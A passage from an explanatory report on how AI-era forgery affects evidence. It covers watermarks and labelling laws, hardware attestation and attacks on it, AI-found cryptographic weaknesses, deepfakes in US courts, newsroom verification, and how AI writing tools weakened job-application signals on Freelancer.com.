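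AI labels also become less informative as ordinary software uses more AI. Some photo apps use AI to touch up pictures without the user realising it. If, hypothetically, 40 percent of genuine photographs and 80 percent of deceptive ones carried an AI label, a deceptive picture would be only twice as likely as a genuine one to have the label. Information about what changed would be far more useful.

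### What a watermark adds

An invisible watermark can survive changes that destroy a manifest, such as a screenshot or compression. But detecting a watermark is a statistical judgement, whereas checking a signature gives a definite yes or no. Watermarks are also easier to forge than signatures, so an attacker may be able to add an AI watermark to a genuine photograph. Young and colleagues find that a watermark alone can never give high confidence that a file is identical to the one originally marked.

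Skilled attackers can also remove watermarks. Young and colleagues cite methods that remove nearly all of them with little loss of image or sound quality, and even beginners can remove visible labels. If the detector is public, an attacker can keep altering a file and testing it until the detector no longer finds the watermark. In text, paraphrasing can destroy a watermark, and short passages contain too few words for reliable detection.

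Finding a watermark is much more informative than not finding one. Suppose that 60 percent of AI pictures carry a watermark that a detector can read, and that the detector wrongly finds one in 1 real picture out of 10,000. Ignoring forged watermarks, a detection is 6,000 times as likely for an AI picture as for a real one. Finding no watermark is only about 2.5 times as likely for a real picture as for an AI one (0.9999 / 0.40). If forgers choose generators without watermarks, so that only 5 percent of their pictures carry one, that ratio falls to about 1.05. The fake photograph of Mitch McConnell in hospital carried a watermark, but a more careful forger could have avoided one.

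### What labelling laws require

Several governments now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. The table lists the main duties and the starting dates that Young and colleagues gave in January 2026. California was still amending its law then, and some dates may have changed since.

| Law | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules on deep synthesis | Providers must attach marks to AI-generated or edited content, with conspicuous labels where it may mislead. Nobody may remove the labels. | Already in force |
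| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Providers must disclose that generative AI made the output, and do so clearly for realistic voices, images and video. | January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can read, as far as technically feasible. | August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | AI providers must add a hidden disclosure, offer a visible one, and publish a tool that detects their own content. | August 2026 |
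| The same act | Large platforms must detect standard provenance data and show it to users. | January 2027 |
| The same act | Makers of new cameras and recorders must offer users the option of adding provenance data. | January 2028 |

The rules in the first four rows of this timetable apply at the end of 2026. They mostly govern AI output, and none requires an ordinary person to sign a genuine recording. The EU law allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Fines that large give a big company a strong incentive to comply, but they give almost no incentive to an anonymous forger running a free model on his own computer.

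California requires disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues argue that no current method achieves this against a capable attacker. They also worry that the duty on platforms could lead platforms to display unsigned metadata, because some widely used formats have no signatures. Marks that a skilled forger can remove are still useful, because many people share AI pictures without trying to hide their origin.

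### How a chip vouches for software

Attestation applies the same idea to computers. It is a signed statement by a chip about which device and software produced an output. Cloud companies offer it with trusted execution environments, parts of a server that the chip isolates and encrypts so that even the server's operator should not be able to look inside. A typical check has four steps:

1. When the protected software starts, the chip computes a hash of it, called a measurement.
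2. A customer sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer her with an old report.
3. The chip signs a report containing the measurement and the random number, using a key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the software she expected.

A valid report proves that a chip with a certified key reported that this software was loaded. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the version on AMD's server chips, explains that the report shows which code the machine loaded but not whether the code is correct. The customer still has to trust AMD, the cryptography, the chip's internal software and whoever houses the machine. Attested software can also be given fake input, just as a camera can be pointed at a screen. Properly attested accounting software will process a forged invoice correctly, but this doesn't make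 the invoice genuine.

Phones can use attestation to show that an unmodified program signed a picture. AI companies can also use it to show which model produced an answer (discussed in a later section).

### TEE.fail and physical access

In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack on attestation that requires physical access to the server. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory and lets an attacker observe the data passing between them. The data is encrypted, but the chips encrypt a given value at a given memory address the same way every time. The attacker can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and eventually work out a secret key.

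On recent Intel servers that counted as fully up to date, the researchers obtained a key that let them sign attestation reports for unprotected software. They also used a report from a different computer to pass Nvidia's attestation check while running AI workloads outside the protected area. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, a software computer running on a shared physical one.

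Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. Anyone with a stolen key can sign any number of false reports until somebody notices the theft and revokes the key.

Neither Intel nor AMD treated the attack as a flaw it had to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain outside the protections Intel claims for the product. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. This matches both companies' documentation, but many customers had relied on attestation because they did not trust the person holding the server. Some blockchain networks, for example, let anyone join with a machine that could produce a valid attestation report.

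Software updates cannot fix the cause. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fixing it requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, and that in the meantime machines in tightly guarded data centres are much harder to attack. Chuang and colleagues report that several networks have begun to check a machine's location or accept only specific processors known to be in safe places.

An ordinary attestation report does not show where the machine is. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual says he can run Google's published startup software on a machine in his basement and get a report that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre. Intel has designed a way for data-centre operators to sign a statement that they control a particular machine, but had not yet released the tools when he wrote. Such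 a statement would close an important gap, but the customer would have to trust the operator, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

The engineer considers secret legal orders a more realistic threat to some customers than an intruder with a circuit board. A government could compel the operator to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer, so its spies would not need to get past the guards.

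### Attacks since TEE.fail

TEE.fail only observed memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) describes a device, built from about $159 of parts, that interferes with it. The device silently discards some of the processor's writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. On Intel servers, the researchers used this to make a machine under their control pass attestation as a trusted one. An attacker must also control the server's software, but needs physical access only once, briefly, to install the device. A technician or someone in the supply chain could provide that access.

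DDRop was the first device of its kind to alter the data stored in the current generation of server memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Earlier devices for that memory could only read data, and had to slow the machine down to do so. DDRop works at full speed, which makes it harder to notice.

An attack called Mior, made public in November 2026, produced false attestation reports on an AMD server. The attacker needs control of the server's management and startup software, together with a device such as a graphics card. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless software. AMD lists corrected firmware for the flaw, dated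 August, and planned to send server makers a further update in December. Customers remain exposed until their server maker supplies the update and the operator installs it.

Attackers can also misuse a genuine report without altering it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on how customers connect to attested servers. A customer can check a genuine report from a legitimate server and still send her data to a different, compromised machine. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

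Attestation is still useful despite these results. A remote thief with only a laptop still cannot produce a valid report, and neither can an AI model that writes a convincing description of a secure server. But someone with access to the machine may now be able to produce a false report with less than $1,000 of equipment. If the server's operator would gain millions from deceiving the customer, that cost will not deter them, and the customer has to rely on guards, audits and the operator's reputation.

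### The mathematics underneath

The attacks so far have mostly bypassed the cryptography. Someone who broke the cryptography itself could forge signatures without touching a camera or server. Every device that used the same method would be vulnerable at once, so signatures from a hundred such cameras are not fully independent evidence, even if the owners don't know each other.

RSA depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve signatures, which AMD uses for attestation, depend on a different hard problem. A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve both, so governments and companies are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. ML-DSA, the main new signature standard in the United States, depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

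AI systems are finding weaknesses in both old and new cryptographic methods. In November 2026, Digg reported that Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA. One lets an attacker get around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring many keys together. Standards bodies retired 1024-bit keys years ago, so the main danger is to old equipment and archives that still depend on them.

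On 30 November, Anthropic published results that one of its AI models had found about lattices, including a new quantum attack on some of the problems behind ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concludes that using the attack against the current standards would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The new attack matters because of how its difficulty grows as keys get larger.

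An attack can be a theoretical advance and still be useless against today's keys. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old attack takes 2^(n/10) steps for a key of size n, and the new one takes 2^(10 × (log₂ n)²). For n = 1,024, the old attack takes about 2^102 steps and the new one takes 2^1000. For n = 65,536, the old attack takes about 2^6554 steps and the new one takes 2^2560. The new attack is faster only for keys much larger than those in use, but it shows that making keys larger adds less protection than people had thought.

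The security firm Trail of Bits likewise says in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack but does not know whether the improvements will extend to the standards. It recommends continuing the transition while combining two methods that depend on different kinds of mathematics. A forger would then have to break both, which helps unless a single discovery defeats them together. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them much faster.

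In a separate warning on 2 December, the US National Security Agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems already in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery new and valid but declined to name the algorithms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it affects the signatures in cameras and servers. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), a news report by the anoni.net community, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that their researchers had found these weaknesses and that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. There was still no public record of anyone actually breaking encryption that is in use.

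Signatures have to last longer than many other uses of cryptography. A court may examine a photograph twenty years after someone took it. If researchers have broken the signature method by then, a forger could make a new picture and sign it with a false date from 2026. A genuine signature from 2026 could then be trusted only with independent proof that it existed before the break, such as an entry in a public log. Cameras also stay in use for years, and one that cannot switch to a new signature method may become untrustworthy while it still takes good pictures. The British agency NCSC warns in *Cryptographic agility* (2026) that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to and that their plans have to keep up.

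### What an unsigned file should count for

Most genuine recordings still have no signature, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of forgery. Suppose 2 percent of the genuine clips that reach a viewer have a valid camera signature, compared with 0.1 percent of fakes. A valid signature then multiplies the odds that a clip is genuine by 20. A missing signature multiplies them by 0.98 / 0.999, or about 0.98, so odds of 4 to 1 fall only to about 3.9 to 1.

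The figures would change if nearly every camera signed its pictures and websites preserved the manifests. If 90 percent of genuine clips and 1 percent of fakes were signed, the ratio for a missing signature would be 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1, which would lower the same odds to 0.4 to 1. Forgers would then find it harder to get unsigned clips believed, but so would honest people who have old phones or who remove manifests because the details could put them in danger. Young and colleagues expect viewers to become more suspicious of unsigned media as signing spreads, and warn that genuine footage of atrocities could lose credibility.

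Whether a missing signature is suspicious depends more on where the picture appears than on how common signatures are overall. If a news agency signs every photograph it publishes, an unsigned picture on its own website deserves suspicion. A missing signature is no reason to suspect the same picture in a group chat, because forwarding may have removed it. A viewer can look for the signed version on the agency's site or ask the person who took the picture for the original file. If no signed version exists, she has to judge the picture by where it came from and who else saw the event.

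## Institutional records and courts

When a file has no signature, people have to rely on what others recorded about it or about the event it shows. Institutional records help because their weight as evidence hardly depends on how they look. Anyone could type the text of a land register entry, but buyers rely on the entry because of who made it, when, and who can change it.

### What gives a record weight

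A record is strong evidence when:

- its maker wrote it at the time, before anyone knew what a later dispute would be about;
- the maker has a duty to be accurate and gains nothing from either answer;
- the people in the dispute cannot alter it;
- other records match it or depend on it, so a forger would have to change those too;
- falsifying it can cost someone a job, a licence or their freedom.

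| Condition | Land register | Hospital file | Company's own website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made at the time | Yes, when a sale goes through | Mostly, since staff write notes during treatment or soon after | Sometimes, but the company can change the date |
| Accurate and neutral | Yes, in most disputes over ownership | Yes for a claim against a driver, no for a claim against the hospital | No |
| Out of the parties' reach | Yes | Out of the patient's reach, but not the hospital's | No |
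| Tied to other records | Mortgages, tax bills, earlier deeds | Laboratory, pharmacy and billing records | Few |
| Penalties for falsehood | Prosecution for fraud | Dismissal, loss of licence, prosecution | Mostly weak |

A hospital file is more trustworthy when the hospital is not a party to the dispute. Suppose a cyclist says that a driver broke her arm on 3 May. If she sues the driver, the file is close to ideal evidence of the fracture and its date, because the hospital has no stake in the case and the X-ray, the prescription and the bill all carry the same date. If she sues the hospital for setting the bone badly, her opponent controls the file, and she would want to see the log of who edited it and when. In both cases the file is weak evidence of what caused the injury, because a note that a car hit her only records what she told a nurse.

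A company's website fails most of the conditions, but it is still good evidence of what the company claims, such as its current prices. It is also good evidence for admissions that hurt the company, such as a notice recalling faulty heaters, because the company would be unlikely to publish them if they weren't true.

### A copy and the entry itself

A land register entry is stronger evidence when the buyer looks it up herself than when the seller supplies an extract, even though the wording may be identical. Anyone can now generate a convincing extract, with the right crest and stamp. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 percent of genuine sellers can show an extract naming them as owner, and that 33 percent of fraudulent sellers forge one. A genuine seller is then 3 times as likely as a fraudulent one to supply such an extract (0.99 / 0.33). If the buyer looks up the entry herself, a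 fraudulent seller passes only if he has already got the register changed. If 1 in 500 has managed that, a genuine seller is 495 times as likely as a fraudulent one to be listed as the owner (0.99 / 0.002).

The buyer also has to find the register's website herself, since a link in the seller's email may lead to a fake. Hospital files are private, so an insurer can't look one up, but with the patient's consent it can have the hospital send the file directly instead of accepting the patient's printout.

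US federal courts still accept some copies largely on their appearance. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, explains that under Rule 902(1) a public record with a seal and a signature needs no witness to vouch for it. Seals were harder to imitate when they were physical. A lawyer who doubts a seal can still ask the issuing office whether it holds the original document.

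### How false entries get into genuine records

A forger who can't break into a property register may be able to trick a clerk into changing it by submitting a forged deed and passport. Anyone who then checks the genuine register will see him wrongly listed as the owner.

Cheaper forgery can make a register less reliable even if no one attacks its computers. For example, if 1 application in 200 is fraudulent and clerks miss 10 percent of those, about 1 new entry in 2,000 is false. If AI makes forged papers so cheap and convincing that 1 application in 20 is fraudulent and clerks miss 40 percent, about 1 new entry in 50 is false, though older entries remain as reliable as before.

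A land registry can limit this kind of fraud by writing to the current owner, at the address already on file, before it changes an entry. A better forged passport doesn't help an applicant pass this second-channel check. The check works badly when a house is empty or its owner has died, so those properties remain the easiest to steal.

A corrupt clerk can falsify a record without forged papers. The cost of forgery is then the bribe, which has to be large enough to make up for the risk of prison, and generative AI has hardly changed that amount. Requiring two clerks for each change raises the bribe needed, as does keeping a log of edits that neither clerk can delete.

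Some forgers invent an institution instead of imitating a real one. A fake clinic can have a website with staff biographies, a phone line with a synthetic receptionist, and a page that confirms the forged medical certificate. Someone checking the certificate should look for the clinic in a record the forger doesn't control, such as the regulator's list of licensed clinics.

### Public logs and timestamps

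An append-only log is a list that its keeper can add to but can't secretly rewrite. Each time the keeper adds an entry, software computes a new hash, the kind of fingerprint that cameras sign, from the entry and the hash before it:

new hash = hash(previous hash, new entry)

If the keeper changes entry 500, hash 500 and every later hash change too, so anyone who saved a later hash can detect the change. Large logs arrange the hashes in a tree, so a user can confirm that an entry is in a log of a million by computing about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is roughly a million.

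A dishonest keeper might still show different lists to different people, so users need to compare their latest hashes in public. The timestamping company Surety, which built on a method that Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta published in 1991, began printing its hashes in the *New York Times* in 1995. A forger would have had to replace old newspapers in libraries across the country to backdate a document.

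The largest logs today list the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority, and issued themselves a false certificate for Google. Engineers at Google then proposed that authorities record every certificate in public logs. A log lets a website's real owner discover a false certificate, though it doesn't stop a corrupt or careless authority from issuing one.

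A timestamp in such a log proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not that its contents are true. A forger can enter a thousand different fakes before an election and later reveal only the one that fits the result, which will have a genuine timestamp.

Timestamps are most useful for files from before forgery became easy. Suppose half of the people making a certain kind of false accusation could support it today with a convincing video, but only 1 in 500 could have done so in 2015. A convincing video then has a likelihood ratio of at most 2 if someone could have made it this year, and at most 500 if a log shows that it existed in 2015. Proof of the date has to come from outside the file, for example from a log or a library's dated copy, because anyone can edit the date in the file. Timestamps can also help with recent recordings. If a witness logs her video ten minutes after a car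 crash, a forger would have had very little time to invent footage that agrees with evidence nobody had yet collected.

### Chain of custody

Few items that reach a court have an entry in a public log, so courts rely on a chain of custody, a documented history of who held an item and what they did to it. With a suspect's phone, the usual steps are roughly these:

1. The officer who takes the phone writes down the time and place, seals it in a numbered bag and signs the label.
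2. Everyone who receives the bag checks the seal and signs for it.
3. A technician copies the phone's memory, computes a hash of the copy and examines only the copy.
4. Before the trial, an expert computes the hash again. If it matches, nobody has changed the copy since the technician made it.

The chain of custody begins when the police take the phone, so it doesn't cover a generated video the owner put there the day before. Judges also need to ask about the evidence's history before the seizure. An agenda book published by U.S. Courts (2026) describes a guide for judges from the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute. The guide advises them to ask where an item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what else supports it.

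### The low threshold of Rule 901

Under Rule 901(a), a party who offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Testimony from a witness who says "I was there, and that is how it looked" is usually enough. A judge who thinks a video has only a 30 percent chance of being genuine should generally still let the jury see it and decide whether to believe it, as long as a reasonable juror could disagree with the judge.

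Such a low threshold makes sense if jurors can identify fakes. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reports that three legal scholars call this an unstated premise of the evidence rules. The experiments described earlier give little reason to believe that jurors can do so.

### Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield

In September 2025 a California judge, Victoria Kolakowski, dismissed a civil case because the plaintiffs had submitted deepfakes. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the plaintiffs were representing themselves and had asked her to decide the case in their favour without a trial. Berman, writing for EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, quotes her order at length.

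Two of the videos appeared to show a witness named Geri Haas. The woman's face barely moved, her mouth didn't match her words, and the footage looped. Another exhibit seemed to be a real recording of Haas, and when Kolakowski compared the three, the accent, gestures and word choice were quite different. At a hearing, Maridol Mendones, one of the plaintiffs, said that some of the people in the suspect exhibits were dead or unreachable.

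Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions under oath. Mendones said that the videos involved AI and blamed Haas for supplying them. But the metadata, the descriptive data attached to the file, listed an iPhone 6 Plus as the device that recorded one of them, and that phone is far too old to run Apple's AI features. Someone might have used another company's AI software, but then the video wasn't the phone recording that its metadata described. The metadata also contained a copyright claim, which phones don't normally add, so Kolakowski suspected that someone had edited the metadata.

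Other exhibits failed on ordinary details. A picture supposedly from a doorbell camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background. Two sets of messages that the plaintiffs said came from different apps had the same menu bar. Berman compares the case to *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, in which a forensic expert showed that the plaintiff's iPhone 5 could not have displayed an emoji in the text message she offered as evidence. In both cases the forged item conflicted with easily checked facts about the device.

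The order gives less reason for confidence that courts can detect better forgeries. Kolakowski suspected four more exhibits but wrote that the court "does not have the time, funding, or technical expertise" to analyse them. She ended the whole case rather than exclude only the proven fakes, because others might get through. That penalty gives people with a genuine claim more reason not to forge evidence, since they could lose the claim, but it can't deter someone who expects never to be caught.

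### How often courts meet deepfakes

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed the country's federal judges. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 931 replied, a 45 percent response rate, and that 15 of them (1.6 percent) had seen a party challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake. Most of the 15 had seen it only once.

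The survey counted challenges to evidence, so its total could include genuine recordings that were wrongly challenged and would miss fakes that nobody noticed. One judge described a Texas case in which a person was indicted because of fabricated recordings that a confidential informant had given the government. The case was later dropped, and the fabrication was revealed in open court when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the recordings, but the case shows that fabricated evidence can lead to an indictment before anyone exposes it. The survey also left out state courts, which hear most family disputes. One Virginia judge has called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

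### The proposed Rules 901(c) and 707

The Advisory Committee has drafted two rules on AI. Rule 901(c) concerns evidence that one side says is an AI fake. Rule 707 concerns evidence known to come from an AI system, such as a face-recognition match, when no expert testifies about it.

| Rule | What it would require | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 901(c) | A party who alleges an AI fake must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The side offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. | Working draft |
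| 707 | AI output offered without an expert must meet the standards of reliability for expert testimony. | Published for comment in August 2025, then revised and held back for more study |

In May 2026 the committee, citing the small number of known deepfake cases, decided not to advance either rule until it had heard from technical experts that autumn. Neither rule is among the proposals on which U.S. Courts is accepting comments until February 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as gradually moving towards shelving the whole project.

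Under the draft of Rule 901(c), simply calling a video a deepfake would not be enough to start an inquiry. This limits the liar's dividend, but it could be hard on an innocent person facing a flawless fake, who may have little to offer except a denial. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, has suggested eight facts that could justify an inquiry, including odd metadata, a missing original file, a gap in the chain of custody and independent evidence that contradicts the item. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. An innocent person could therefore challenge a fake that looks perfect, provided the other side can't explain where it came from.

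The side offering the item would then face a harder test than it does now. According to the committee's draft note, a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough, because a person can sincerely believe a deepfake is genuine. The draft also covers public records and newspapers that courts now accept without a witness.

Courts can already stop lawyers from exploiting general doubt about whether evidence is real. The committee cites a case in which a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in dispute. In another, a court overturned a verdict after the defence lawyer called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without basis. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes similar guidance in Canada, where an Ontario court rejected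 unsupported claims of tampering with police body-camera footage.

Rule 707 has divided commenters more sharply. The American Civil Liberties Union says prosecutors already present AI output without experts, while the US Department of Justice sees no demonstrated need for a rule. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, thinks existing rules can handle forgeries but sees a gap here. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

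### Whether judges should screen recordings more strictly

In 2020, Riana Pfefferkorn expected the procedures courts had developed against manipulated evidence to work against deepfakes too. Diamantis and colleagues extend this view to undetectable fakes. They think the rules may need small adjustments but expect the main change to come from jurors becoming better judges of recordings.

Cheng (2026) writes in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* that people start with a rough idea of how often a kind of evidence is forged, which he calls a base rate. When printing was expensive, a printed letterhead was harder to forge than a handwritten note, but cheap colour printers made the letterhead the easier of the two to forge. Similarly, he expects jurors to trust video less as fakes spread.

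Courts have also distrusted pictures before. They traditionally treated a photograph as an illustration of a witness's testimony, only as credible as the witness who vouched for it. But no witness could vouch for security camera footage of an empty shop, so courts began to admit such footage on evidence that the recording process was reliable. Cheng says that if fakes become perfect and free, the old approach will prove right, and courts can return to it without new rules.

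This argument explains how jurors could avoid being fooled on average, but not how they would recognise a particular fake. If they correctly believe that one video in five is forged, they will doubt the other four as well. Cheng accepts that jurors unfamiliar with deepfakes may misjudge them for a while. He compares this to eyewitness identification, which jurors also trust too much and which courts mostly handle through cross-examination, experts and jury instructions. But mistaken eyewitnesses have helped convict many innocent people. A New Jersey case he cites also introduced a screening hearing before a judge, which is close to what the reformers want.

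Rebecca Delfino proposed in 2023 that the judge should decide whether a recording is more likely than not authentic before the jury sees it. One reason is that people have trouble disregarding a convincing fake, even after they learn it is fake. Capra adds that judges will see many disputed recordings over the years, while a juror may see only one. Maura Grossman and Paul Grimm would admit a suspected fake only if its value as evidence outweighed the risk of prejudice. John LaMonaca would require corroboration.

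Judges, however, are no better than jurors at spotting fakes by eye. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, said at the committee's October 2026 meeting that she did not believe any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in the future. Judges' advantage is that they can demand the original file, the device and the person who made the recording, and exclude the item if nobody can produce them.

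Stricter screening would also exclude some genuine evidence. A tenant who filmed a threat on a phone she has since lost can't document her video's history the way a bank can document its security footage. Her video may still have a likelihood ratio of 2 or 3, which would be useful alongside other evidence. Whether a judge should exclude it depends mostly on whether jurors would give it the small weight it deserves or treat it as proof. The draft of Rule 901(c) limits the harm by applying the higher standard only after the other side has produced a specific reason for doubt. However, Capra calculated that the rule could take effect no earlier than December 2028 even if the committee approved it for public comment in May 2026, and the committee did not give that approval.

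### How newsrooms establish a fact

Journalists face the same problem, but they can't order anyone to hand over a file as a judge can. In 2026, researchers at Princeton distinguished authentication, verification and transparency as three parts of journalists' work.

Suppose a newsroom receives a video of a dam bursting. Authentication means establishing where the file came from and whether anyone has altered it, so an editor asks the person who filmed it for the original and calls him back. Verification means establishing whether the dam burst, so the editor compares the landmarks with satellite pictures, checks the river gauges and phones people who live downstream. An authentic video could show a different dam or an old flood. If the video is fake, the dam could still have burst, and the river gauges would show it.

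Transparency means telling readers what the newsroom checked and what it could not confirm. Readers can't repeat most of the checks, but they can use the explanation to judge whether several reports are independent. If three newspapers say they relied on one agency's copy of a video, the reader has one source, or two if one of the newspapers also sent a reporter to the scene.

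## Signals that are expensive to fake

Economists call an act a costly signal when it supports a claim because it would be more expensive, difficult or risky to perform if the claim were false. For example, the threat of dismissal or prison deters officials from falsifying records but places almost no burden on honest officials. AI has made some of these signals easy to fake, including the carefully written job application, but others are about as hard to fake as before.

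### How a costly signal separates people

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains why employers might pay more for a qualification that teaches nothing useful. Suppose an employer can't tell careful bookkeepers from careless ones, and being taken for a careful one is worth €20,000 to an applicant. A home-study course with many written assignments costs a careful person €12,000 in fees and effort. A careless person has to redo so many assignments that the course costs €26,000. The careful applicant gains €8,000 by taking the course and the careless one would lose €6,000. Only careful people take it, so the certificate is strong evidence of care even if nobody learned any bookkeeping.

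In general, a signal separates honest senders from dishonest ones when

cost to an honest sender < gain from being believed < cost to a dishonest sender

The table shows what happens to the course as AI makes it easier.

| Situation | Cost to a careful applicant | Cost to a careless applicant | Who gains by taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | €12,000 | €26,000 | Careful applicants only |
| AI halves the cost | €6,000 | €13,000 | Everyone |
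| AI halves the cost, and employers require two courses | €12,000 | €26,000 | Careful applicants only |
| AI writes every assignment | €500 | €500 | Everyone |
| AI writes every assignment, and employers require 40 courses | €20,000 | €20,000 | Nobody |

When AI halves the effort a course takes for both careful and careless applicants, employers can restore the signal by requiring twice as many courses. When AI makes the effort equal for both groups, no requirement can separate them, because any number of courses that deters careless applicants also deters careful ones.

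Wasting money therefore doesn't by itself prove that someone is honest. If a fund manager burns €10,000 in front of his clients to show that he is honest, a swindler who expects to steal €200,000 from them can do the same. Spending the same amount can still be evidence of honesty if honest people gain more from it than dishonest people do. A restaurant that spends €50,000 on its kitchen needs customers to come back for years, which they won't do if the food is bad.

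### What happened to job applications

The best evidence on how AI affects signals that take effort to produce comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between 2021 and 2024 and the 2.7 million applications they drew. It uses a language model to score how well each proposal was tailored to its job, giving little credit for text pasted from the worker's earlier proposals. It measures effort by the time a worker took between opening the job post and applying.

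Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, workers spent an average of only a minute and a half on an application, but even that small effort was informative. Workers who spent longer wrote better-tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Tailoring a proposal one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. By 2024 the same improvement helped only as much as a $15 cut, and tailoring no longer predicted good work.

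The proposals' scores varied more than before, but the variation no longer reflected effort. In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that wrote a proposal at the click of a button. By 2024 the tool's proposals scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Among workers who used the tool, those who spent longer had lower scores. Effort still predicted a five-star rating, but employers could no longer infer it from the text. The platform could show employers how long each worker had spent, but workers would soon learn to inflate that time by leaving the page open.

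Those results were observed, but Galdin and Silbert used a simulation to find out who loses when writing stops working as a signal. They fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then removed the written proposals, so that employers had to choose by price and visible characteristics such as country and reputation. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

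Able workers lost out partly because they tended to have higher costs and so could not compete on price alone. Employers hired the most able workers with the highest costs 24 percent less often. Average wages fell by 5 percent, which roughly offset the weaker work employers received. The simulation removes one signal and keeps everything else as it was before ChatGPT, so it is not a forecast of the market.

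In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied how employers on the same platform reacted when the writing tool arrived. Their data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months of 2023. They measured tailoring by how many important words a cover letter shared with the job post. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (employers contacting an applicant to talk) weakened by 52 percent. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, became 22 percent stronger.

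Employers couldn't see who had used the tool. The link weakened by 70 percent for letters written with it and by 36 percent for the others, so people who didn't use the tool also got less credit for their letters. Some of them may have used ChatGPT instead. The link weakened by about half among employers who had hired on the platform shortly before the launch, and by just over a quarter among the rest. ChatGPT was already available when the study began, so the link has probably weakened by more than 52 percent since 2022.

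Cui and colleagues found no change in winning bids or in the share of jobs filled or completed. The steady bids don't match the simulated fall in wages, perhaps because employers could partly rely on work histories instead. But completion rates don't show whether employers chose the best applicants. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics, including reputation, account for only about 3 percent of the variation in ability, so a work history may be a poor replacement for a letter that took some effort.

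### When AI help leaves a signal informative

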